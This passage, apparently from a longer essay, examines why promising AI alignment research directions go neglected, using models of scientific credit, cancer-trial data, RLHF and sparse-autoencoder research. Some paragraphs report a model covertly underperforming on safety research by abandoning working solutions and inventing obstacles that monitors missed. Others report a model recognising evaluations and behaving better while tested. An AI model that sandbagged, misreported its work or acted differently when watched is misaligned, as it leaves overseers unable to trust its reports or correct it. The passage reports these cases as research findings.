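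In the formula, c was nearly 1 for emergent misalignment, but s, the chance of seeing that the direction was promising, was close to zero. For the pretraining question, s was high and c was low, because many people could see why it mattered but few could pay to test it. A low cost therefore does not show that somebody has already run the test. If nobody is working on a direction whose first test costs $45, that is a reason to doubt the direction only if people had some reason to run the test.

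Low cost did matter a great deal once the result was public. Within four months, OpenAI had published its own study of what changes inside a model that becomes misaligned in this way, and another team had reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. This resembles the rush to apply BERT, which was also well known and cheap to try.

### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents are making many first tests cheaper. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, its report of 20 November 2026, puts that length at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly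 software-based tasks. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

A first experiment in many alignment directions, like the pilot in the invented example, is about the size of a three-day programming job. A researcher who understands the question but not the usual software can now hand much of that work to an agent and skip part of the retraining. This makes more directions worth trying. It should also gradually make neglect more informative, since there are fewer possible explanations for why nobody has worked on a direction that anyone could have tested over a weekend.

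Agents save more work on some projects than on others, though. An agent can write the code for a pretraining experiment, but somebody still has to pay for the chips, and a company still has to grant access to its models. METR's longest tasks have answers that a program can check. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but a person who asks an agent for a new theory of how goals form in a neural network will have to judge the answer themselves, which may take as long as before.

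Agents may also do worse on safety research than on other research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent in matched tasks framed as research on making models more capable. At those rates, each completed safety item takes 1.6 times as many attempts. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap, so other agents may not have it.

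OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. But GPT-6 Astra did not refuse openly. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed this.

For someone testing a direction nobody has worked on, the invented obstacles are worse than the extra attempts because they look like evidence that the direction does not work. If an agent runs the three-month pilot in the earlier example and wrongly reports failure for four in ten good directions, a reported failure should lower the chance that the direction is good from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. A researcher who trusts the agent completely will put that chance at zero and tell colleagues that somebody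 has already tried the idea. To avoid this, a person has to read through what the agent did, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

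## What a researcher gains from being right about a direction

Cheaper experiments only help if somebody has a reason to run them. Suppose a researcher knows that a direction, D, will matter a great deal in five years, although almost nobody works on it today. An investor who similarly knew that a share priced at $100 was worth $110 could make $100 on a stake of $1,000, or $100,000 on a stake of $1 million. The investor would not have to understand the company's products, persuade colleagues or do any of the company's work.

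The researcher has nothing like this to buy, because there are no shares in D. The nearest thing is shares in an AI company that may one day use D's results, but D would barely affect their price. A patent protects a particular invention, and much alignment research consists of experiments, arguments and theorems that nobody can patent. The researcher also can't sell short a crowded direction they know is worthless. At best, somebody may have opened a prediction market on a question about D, where the researcher could place a small bet. The researcher would also struggle to sell the insight to a funder, who can't tell what it is worth before hearing it and doesn't need to pay for it afterward.

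A researcher who is right about a direction, D, can only work on it, for roughly the same salary as working on anything else. If D could occupy thirty people for ten years, one researcher can do ten of the 300 person-years of work, and will earn the same salary whether D turns out to be mildly useful or the most important work in the field. An investor can sell at a profit once others buy the same share and raise its price. Researchers who follow someone into a direction cite that person's papers, but they also compete for the next results. The citations and the reputation they bring are almost the only reward for having been right.

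### Credit

Credit, the recognition of their peers, helps scientists get jobs, grants and prizes. Under the priority rule, the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In the rule's pure form, someone who makes the same discovery a week later gets nothing. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains the rule by its benefits to society. Repeating a discovery usually adds little, so a good reward scheme should not encourage many people to pursue the same one.

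In practice, the penalty for losing a race is smaller than this. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* uses a public database of protein structures to identify races between teams of structural biologists. The teams that lost were less likely to publish in top journals, but their papers received only 21 per cent fewer citations.

A researcher gets citations only from people who understand the work and have a use for it, whereas an investor can sell shares to people who know nothing about the company. There are hardly any such people in a direction nobody has worked on, so the researcher who opens it has to wait for others to join. If they never do, the researcher gets no credit for having been right.

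Working without rivals does have one advantage, because the researcher can take as long as the work needs. Stein (2021), in a doctoral thesis on the economics of science, models how a scientist decides how long to keep improving a piece of work when a rival may publish first.

### When competition for credit spreads people out

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that scientists who want a prize may serve their field better than scientists who want only the truth. He imagined a community of chemists trying to work out the structure of a very important molecule. They can either take X-ray photographs or guess at the structure and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so the chemists who want only the truth all use them. In Kitcher's story, only model-building can solve this problem, so these chemists have not solved it.

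The chemists in a neighbouring country are "ruthless egoists" who want the prize for finding the structure. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. Each chemist's chance of winning with a method therefore falls as more people use it, so some of the egoists will prefer the method with fewer users.

In an invented example, there are 20 chemists and at most one of the methods can work. With unlimited staff, X-rays would have a 50 per cent chance of success and model-building 30 per cent. With n people, a method's chance is

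p(1 − e^(−0.3n))

where p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. The first few people on a method therefore make the most difference. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of the prize, but one who switches to model-building has a 7.8 per cent chance. Others follow until 13 use X-rays and seven build models, when nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then 75 per cent, very close to the best it could achieve.

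Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of people before they are likely to work. Suppose six people are enough to give either method its full chance, and with fewer than six the chance is

p(3n² − n³/3)/36

A lone model-builder now has only a 2.2 per cent chance of success, which is worse than the 2.5 per cent chance of the prize from staying with X-rays. Nobody switches, although everyone knows that the community would do much better if seven of them did:

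| X-rays / model-building | Chance of success if the first people help most | Chance of success if a method needs six people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 19 / 1 | 58% | 52% |
| 13 / 7 | 75% | 80% |
| 11 / 9 | 76% | 80% |

In the formula for weighing neglect, s and c are both 1 here, because everyone can see that model-building is promising and has the resources to try it. But r is zero, so nobody would work on model-building.

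If two chemists switched together, each would have a 3.9 per cent chance of the prize, and others would then follow. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory heads who can move a whole group at once. The 68 technical AI safety organisations counted in 2025 averaged about nine full-time staff, so one of them could supply a critical mass of six if its funders agreed.

### What the models leave out

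Strevens built on Kitcher's work by comparing the priority rule with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much they raise their project's chance of success. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) agree that the priority rule comes closer to the best division of effort in Strevens's model. The rule draws more people to the project that is more likely to succeed, which is useful when a second success would add nothing.

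Muldoon and Weisberg object that both Kitcher and Strevens assume scientists know how many people are working on each project and how that number affects its chance of success. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, each rewarded for their own contribution. When all the scientists could see each other's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the best arrangement. They then let each scientist see only nearby colleagues. As the range of vision fell from 24 units to 12, the majority moved to the easier project, and below seven units nobody worked on the harder one.

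The simulated scientists misjudged how crowded the easier project was because they ignored the scientists they could not see. Real researchers would allow for people they can't see. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that researchers would still guess badly, because they mostly know others who work on similar problems and seldom know how large their field is. Alignment researchers can at least look up rough head counts in the annual reviews of their field.

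When the scientists saw everything but disagreed about how hard the projects were, the errors were smaller. In most tests, 1 to 12 per cent of the scientists chose the wrong project. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to worsen the crowding in both situations, though they argued this from their results and did not simulate it.

Consolation credit like that in structural biology also weakens the incentive to leave a crowded method. Kitcher's egoists leave because they would have to share one prize. If everyone on a successful method got at least 79 per cent of the winner's credit, a chemist using X-rays would do much better to stay, and all 20 would stay in both examples. This is an extreme case, since most people in a crowded field do not finish just behind the winner. But where being one of many still earns a respectable publication, competition pushes people towards neglected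 directions less strongly than in the models.

The priority rule also rewards whoever is first, before anyone knows whether the result will hold up. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) argues that Strevens's defence of the rule depends on strong assumptions about how often other scientists can replicate a finding.

### Who joins the race for a big problem

Kitcher's chemists all have the same ability, and all of them work on the molecule. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, drop both assumptions. In their model, a scientist can keep doing everyday research or join the race to solve a problem that everyone recognises as important. A scientist who joins can expect to gain

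(V − xd) · h/H − F

where V is the credit for solving the problem and h is the scientist's "scientific capital", meaning their ability and resources. H is the total capital of everyone in the race, so h/H is the scientist's chance of winning. The problem's difficulty is d, a unit of capital would earn x per unit of time in everyday research, and F is the cost of entering.

In their example, V is 20, x is 1, d is 5 and F is 4. Alice, an eminent scholar, has a capital of 10, her colleague Bob has 5, and Carol, who is just starting her career, has 4. If Alice and Bob race, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. A race between Alice and Carol would also be stable, but Bergstrom and colleagues show that the most likely outcome is the one in which the scientists with the most capital take part.

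These calculations don't depend on what the solution is worth to anyone else. Suppose society bears the same costs as the scientists and discounts future benefits at 10 per cent a year. If the solution brings society benefits of 10 a year, Bergstrom and colleagues' formula for social welfare favours leaving the problem to Alice, and Bob's effort is wasted. If it brings benefits of 100 a year, all three should work on it. The credit is the same in both cases, so Alice and Bob join and Carol stays out.

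Their model is about problems whose importance everyone recognises. Few people would give much credit for a solution in a direction like D. If V were 8 instead of 20, even Alice would expect to lose 1 by working on the problem alone. Nobody would work on it, even if it were worth 100 a year to society.

Giving credit for partial results can also leave too few people working on the later stages of a problem. In another example, Daniela and Elton study how a disease spread from songbirds to poultry. Sequencing the bacterium's genome brings 60 units of credit, and explaining how the mutations work brings 30. If they can publish each stage separately, Elton helps with the sequencing and then leaves, because he would have to put in 6 units to enter the second stage and could expect only 5.6 back. If they could publish only the complete solution, both would stay to the end.

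Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that society can be better off when scientists do not share partial results. Their example supports only part of this. With the values they give, keeping Elton in the race shortens the average time to a full solution by about 5 per cent. That seems too little to justify his extra work, unless the solution is worth many times more than they assume. Still, the example shows how researchers can take up a direction for an easy first result and leave before the harder work begins.

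### Faster methods that few people adopted

At least one method in the history of statistical computing was clearly better, easy to try and quick to check, but did not spread fast. If credit worked like profit, a method with those advantages would have spread fast.

Bayesian statisticians often have to average over probability distributions that are too complicated to handle exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods approximate the average by taking a long random walk that visits more probable values more often. Physicists invented these methods in the early 1950s, and a leading statistics journal published a general version in 1970, but Bayesian statisticians did not start using them until about 1990.

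In 1987 physicists devised a faster version, now called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It replaces many short random steps with long moves, calculated as if a ball were rolling over a landscape. The statistician Radford Neal began using it in 1992 to fit neural networks. He showed that it was often hundreds or thousands of times faster than simpler methods, and promoted it in talks, a thesis and a book. Few other statisticians took it up until he reviewed it in 2010. It is now standard in widely used software such as Stan.

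The delay before 1990 may have had little to do with rewards. Neal thinks hardly anyone knew both what the physicists' methods could do and what Bayesian statisticians needed to calculate. This explanation is less convincing after 1993, when Neal published a review that explained almost all the physicists' methods in terms statisticians could follow. Statisticians could then have read about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, tried it and timed it.

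Neal blames such delays at least partly on how researchers earn credit. Extending somebody else's idea seems a worse career move than developing one's own, even if one's own is worse. Applying a method to practical problems does not count as the kind of novelty that leads to tenure, and messy experiments look less impressive than theorems. An investor with a method hundreds of times faster than everyone else's could have kept it secret and traded on it, whereas Neal could only publish it and wait for others to take an interest.

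Part of the delay also has a simpler explanation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs the derivatives of the probability being studied, and its step size has to suit the problem. Before software did it for them, users had to work much of this out by hand, which was manageable for a single model but laborious in routine use.

Gallager's codes of 1963 are weaker evidence about credit. Computers were at first too slow to make much use of them, though this cannot explain why the revival took until 1996. Researchers kept publishing papers on other codes despite good evidence that these would never reach Shannon's limit, which fits Neal's complaint about what earns credit. But better codes also had obvious commercial uses, so somebody could have earned money as well as a reputation from them. Since nobody did, the field's shared blind spot probably mattered more than the lack of a reward.

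### What a company can charge for

Alignment research has a source of reward that most academic fields lack. An AI company has a reason to pay for research that makes models follow instructions better, because it can sell the improved models. It has less reason to pay for research that makes a catastrophe less likely, because it cannot charge everyone else who benefits.

Suppose a company could spend $10 million on research that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 100,000. The expected benefit to the world is $100 million. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that in the disaster, so its own expected benefit is at most $5 million, which is less than the research costs. A project with the same cost that prevents no disasters but brings in $20 million from customers would be profitable. Laws, liability and concern for reputation can narrow the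 gap between the company's benefit and the world's, and some companies may accept the loss because their leaders care about the outcome.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 383 of the companies' papers and 795 of the universities' as research on safety and reliability. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for eight subjects that matter once people are using the models, dividing each paper among institutions according to its authors:

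| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Effects on behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
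| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Across all subjects, there were about 2.3 university papers for each company paper. Relative to that ratio, companies published more on accuracy, which matters to every paying customer, and less on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is what one would expect if companies study what they can charge for.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because the numbers are small and come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. Companies may also do research that they do not publish, to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping people who sue them. Medicine does not fit the pattern well, since hospitals pay for software. The companies also do not neglect safety in general, which accounted for 16 per cent of their generative AI papers, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial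 incentives and to a concern with existential risk that directs attention to the model itself.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of alignment research becoming a product. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how researchers concerned about alignment developed the technique and applied it to language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

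OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. According to Ngo, ChatGPT combined the technique with code from WebGPT, a project that some alignment researchers had joined because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. DeepMind presented its chatbot Sparrow as alignment research, and Ngo thinks Sparrow was important to the later development of Gemini. He concludes that the distinction between alignment research and research on making models more capable is now mostly meaningless.

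In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He starts from the view that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people. He does not think that all RLHF work is useful, or that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He also argues that RLHF mattered little commercially, because training a model to imitate good dialogues works nearly as well. He adds that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt.

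Ngo finds these arguments suspect and cites OpenAI's comparison as evidence that RLHF made a large difference. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Another commenter doubted that RLHF had depended on alignment researchers, since the team that built ChatGPT would probably have used it or something equally good anyway.

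Nobody can rerun these years without RLHF, so its overall effect remains disputed. The dispute matters less for whether RLHF was neglected. If it was valuable to companies, they had good reason to pay for it, and if they would have developed it without alignment researchers, profit alone was enough to keep it from being neglected. Either way, the case fits Christiano's point in the 2021 debate that problems worth a lot of money usually attract many people.

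### Researchers who do not need a reward

Many people work on alignment because they want AI to turn out well. They might take up a promising direction even if it brought them no money or credit, in which case it would not matter that they can't capture the profit from being right. Despite his criticisms, Ngo thinks alignment researchers take their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of similar size.

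Kitcher's model supports this argument. He calls scientists "altruistically rational" if they will work on an approach they think inferior when this helps the whole community. In the example where a method needs six people, one such chemist would switch from X-rays to model-building, because the X-ray work would lose little and the community's chance of success would rise by 2.2 percentage points. A chemist who wanted only the prize would then also have a reason to switch, since the chance of winning it would be 3.9 per cent with the altruist and 2.6 per cent with the X-ray group.

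Conviction alone can have a similar effect. Kitcher mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out.

The sceptic's argument depends on how many judges are altruists, and the formula for weighing neglect can be used to calculate how many it takes. In the earlier example with fifty judges, where r was only 0.05, neglect lowered the chance that a direction was promising from 20 per cent to 16. If five of the judges need no reward, so that their r is 1, the chance falls to 8 per cent. If 25 need none, it falls to 0.4 per cent, and neglect is again strong evidence against the direction, as the sceptic holds.

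These figures are for the case where half of the judges can get the time and money to act. Altruists need funding too, and if only one judge in ten could get both, the estimate with 25 altruists would be 11 per cent.

Researchers with good intentions can also choose badly. Kitcher's high-minded chemists all chose the same method because each asked which method was best and ignored how many others were using it. Ngo describes a less innocent version of this problem. He argues that when researchers justify their work by its distant effects, they have so many possible futures to choose from that they can easily find one in which the work they already want to do is helpful. He says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His account relies on his own memories and on guesses about other people's motives, but researchers at three competing companies did all find reasons to work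 on the same profitable technique.

The 2025 head counts support both sides. Iterative alignment, which improves products, had by far the most staff, but a few people also worked on agent foundations, which no company can expect to sell soon. Altruists keep some unprofitable directions going, though often with too few people to reach a critical mass.

Altruism also cannot replace everything that profit does in a market. Traders who judge well get richer, which gives their opinions more weight. An altruist who is right about a research direction gains such weight only if funders and colleagues notice, and gains no extra working years to spend on the next direction.

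## How soon anyone learns whether a direction was good

Colleagues and funders can tell that a researcher was right only once there are visible results. In financial markets, results come quickly. Funds count their gains and losses every day, so a trader who judged badly on Monday has less money to trade with on Tuesday, without anyone having to admit the mistake or convince a committee of it. Over many bets, money moves to the people who judge well.

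How fast money moves to the traders who know more depends on how often bets settle. In the earlier example of ten traders, the one who knew the subject needed twenty questions to win most of the money. That takes four weeks if one question settles every trading day, but a century if one settles every five years.

Prices can be wrong for a while, but in Shleifer and Vishny's model everyone learns the asset's true value in the third period. A research field has no date when everyone learns what each direction was worth.

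### Three delays

Researchers who start a new direction have to wait for a result, then for confirmation that it is correct, and then for evidence that it mattered. These waits can differ greatly in length. Emergent misalignment took one cheap training run to produce, and another team soon reproduced it. It will take far longer to learn whether the finding helps anyone build safer systems. The field took more than thirty years to learn how good Gallager's error-correcting codes were.

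A much-quoted estimate is that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of such estimates, includes one of 10 to 17 years from discovering a drug to selling it. These waits are long, but doctors eventually see whether patients recover.

Some alignment research is for systems nobody has built yet. Suppose a team develops a method to stop AI systems from deceiving their developers, even when the systems are far more capable than people. The team can try parts of it on today's models, but the full test comes when developers rely on it to control such a system. If the method fails then, they may not get a second attempt.

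They would not learn much from success either, because the system might have behaved well without the method. Suppose the method has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless without it. If nothing goes wrong, the chance that the method works rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56 per cent.

In much alignment research, people learn sooner than this whether a direction was good. For example, a company that trains a model to follow instructions better finds out within weeks whether customers prefer it. But these directions compete for people and money with directions that take longer to judge.

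### Cancer trials

Cancer research offers good evidence of how waiting for a result affects what people work on. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer with it, which takes longer when patients would live for many years without it. One trial for advanced prostate cancer followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. A trial for early prostate cancer followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

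Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, checked whether this pattern is general. They matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, sorted by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Trials that accepted several groups count towards each:

| Patients | Share alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
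| Cancer has returned | Low, but not recorded | Over 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | – | Under 500 |

Among the 201 groups, those with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had, on average, 8.7 per cent fewer trials. Allowing for the number of patients, or for the years of life they lost, made little difference.

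Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific openings. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators have long accepted an early indicator, blood cell counts, in place of survival. At the same survival rate, these blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers. Unlike other cancers, blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Where patients die quickly, so that an early indicator saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. That similarity is hard to explain if blood cancers are just easier to study.

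The effect was also larger for privately funded trials. The number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 per cent for each ten-point increase in survival, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 per cent. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were publicly funded. The registry names a sponsor for only about half of all trials, but Budish and colleagues saw no reason why missing sponsor data should depend on survival.

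They estimate that the longer waits for cancers other than blood cancers led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss comes to $89 billion, with an uncertainty range of $7 billion to $172 billion.

Part of the effect comes from patents, which last 20 years and usually start at the invention, so a long trial leaves a company less time to charge high prices. The study could not separate the effect of patents from that of impatience. Few alignment researchers depend on patents, but many have contracts and grants of two or three years, which have a similar effect.

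An early indicator helps only if it predicts the outcome that people care about. Blood counts seem to do so, because survival improved more for blood cancers than for others between 1973 and 2003, except where survival had been very low to begin with. Tumour shrinkage and delayed tumour growth are worse indicators because they do not reliably mean that patients live longer or better, yet American and European regulators have approved drugs based on them, according to *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care*. Even for blood cancers, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* criticises how few trials now measure survival as their main outcome (12 per cent, against 35 per cent for solid tumours).

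### Confirming that a system is safe

Researchers can quickly check many results in ordinary machine learning. If someone claims that a new model recognises images more accurately, others can run it on the same public test set. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives two reasons why this works less well for alignment. The first is that a safety claim is that a system will not do something, even when users try to make it, while most machine learning research shows that a system can do something. The second is that safety depends on the worst cases, which may be very rare, and most machine learning research reports average performance.

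If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about one in 1,000, so a model that handles a million conversations a day could fail about a thousand times a day. The tester would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

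Even this assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Navaie points out that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, a problem that aircraft engineers largely do not have. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

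A safety claim can be refuted quickly, because a single clear failure is enough, but a researcher whose method works may wait years for anyone to be sure of it.

Navaie also looked at how often outsiders check alignment results. In a pilot sample of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share could be as high as 27.8 per cent, and Navaie was the only person who classified them. The measure also undercounts outside checks, because a paper can seldom cite a later replication. It would have missed the team that reproduced emergent misalignment, for example. The pilot has no comparison group, and Navaie notes that replications are uncommon in ordinary machine learning too. The case that alignment claims are harder to confirm therefore rests more on the argument about rare failures and on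 examples like Sonnet 4.5 than on these ten papers.

### Alice, Bob and their funder

Funders who can't wait to learn which research mattered have to judge it by earlier signs. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, John Wentworth illustrates one consequence with two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant. Alice spends a few months studying how to extract knowledge that is in a model but missing from its answers. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and his funders keep paying him.

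Wentworth thinks Bob has not helped solve any problem that human survival is likely to depend on. But Bob's funders can easily see that he is making progress on something, and they can hardly measure how much that progress matters.

The effect on a whole field can be large even if newcomers choose without bias. Suppose ten people a year start on a hard problem and ten on an easy one. Each year half of those on the hard problem leave because they have nothing to show, and so does a tenth of those on the easy one. The numbers settle at 20 people on the hard problem and 100 on the easy one. These totals depend only on how many people start and leave each year, so they don't show which problem is more important.

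Wentworth adds that many people never get as far as Alice did. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the core of the same hard problem, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier within seconds. She then finds a reason to think the easier work is useful, or her colleagues assume it is and she does not think about it further.

Bob's funders resemble the investors in Shleifer and Vishny's model, who also judge by recent results and may withdraw money from someone who is right. But those investors judge by profits, which are what they want, while Bob's funders want AI to go well and judge by papers. A specialist who can hold on until the price recovers will also have profits to prove he was right, whereas Alice could hold on for ten years and still have nothing that a funder would recognise as proof.

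Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Several readers replied that looking where there is light is often correct. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the keys are under the light, where the drunk would certainly find them, and an 80 per cent chance that they are in the dark park, where he would find them one time in ten. His chance of success is then 20 per cent under the light and 8 per cent in the park. Similarly, Alice's lack of progress is a reason to think that her direction was not promising, at least for her.

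This defence has a limit, though. Once the drunk has searched everywhere under the light, he should go to the park. A researcher on an easy problem gets no such signal to move on, because there is nearly always another small result to publish.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in any field is weak and a few people do good work anyway. On this view, alignment is no worse than other fields, and Wentworth is holding it to an unusually high standard. Wentworth answered that the problem is which work becomes popular, since a field can make progress despite a lot of weak work, but not if everybody copies it. Gao replied that AI researchers had spent years looking down on simply making models larger, but this had not stopped the few who tried it.

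The most serious weakness, which Wentworth states openly, is that he assumes most alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also says that, under the selection model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. So the model explains how a field could end up on easy problems regardless of their value, but it is not evidence that alignment research has gone wrong. In 2025, a few dozen people were still working on the hard problem in the story, although Wentworth might say that most of them work on easier versions of it.

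### Sparse autoencoders

In one popular direction, researchers did find out fairly soon how useful their work was. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding concepts inside a neural network. The network's activity at a given point is a list x of several thousand numbers, which mean little individually. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

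z = σ(Ax + a),  x̂ = Bz + b

Here σ is a simple function that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts A, B, a and b so that the rebuilt list x̂ is close to x while most entries of z stay at zero. Researchers hoped that each entry of z would stand for one concept a person could recognise, such as French text or a request for something illegal.

Two teams showed promising results in 2023, and the method spread fast. In early 2025, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* called it the "hot topic" of the previous year and a half in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The whole field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda about it. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers in the field at three venues in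 2025, after 3.7-fold growth.

Within hours of training a sparse autoencoder, researchers could measure how closely it rebuilt the network's activity and how few entries it used, and they competed to improve both numbers. But nobody knew how these numbers related to practical usefulness. Google DeepMind's team, who spent much of 2024 on the subject, later wrote that in the first six months they had learned little about whether the method could do what they hoped.

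Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task and reported the results in March 2025. The task was to help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that had not appeared in the training examples. The team expected a detector that used only a few clear concepts to cope better with new tricks. They compared it with a linear probe, a much older method that takes a weighted sum of the raw activity and needs little compute.

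The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single entry of z could not learn the training examples. With about 20 entries it learned them but did distinctly worse than the probe on new ones, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it had only the rebuilt activity x̂, which suggests that the autoencoder lost information the task needed. The autoencoder did quickly expose accidental patterns in the data, such as differences in punctuation between harmful and harmless examples.

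Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same on a wide range of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They wanted the method to outperform the alternatives and kept seeing promising results, but these disappeared whenever they looked hard for a good simple alternative. The two studies are not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Smith and colleagues also cited poor results from other teams that had used the method to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour.

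Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and guessed that the field had put too much effort into them. The team still used them to explore a model when researchers do not know what they are looking for. In December 2025, it wrote that it would have learned much faster by testing on practical tasks from the start.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to the test. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce detectors that cope better with new tricks, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method finds the right concepts. Nanda answered that the decision did not rest on this experiment alone. The method had failed several practical tests, it had many known flaws, and its few successes seemed contrived. Nanda thought good uses should be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

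Later evidence has mostly supported the doubts about the fast measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true concepts. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those concepts, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

Researchers had also built a standard set of tests, SAEBench, to compare designs on more than rebuilding. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that an autoencoder could score lower on two of its measures the longer it trained. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, and only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish them. On several others, a different design scored best in each round of training. Someone who ran those tests once and published the result would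 have chosen the top design more or less by chance, and anyone who built on that work would have repeated the error.

Researchers still study sparse autoencoders. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that the method is weak at acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), appeared in October, and a methods paper, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in November. Nanda himself has become even less hopeful. In Wiblin's summary, he thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

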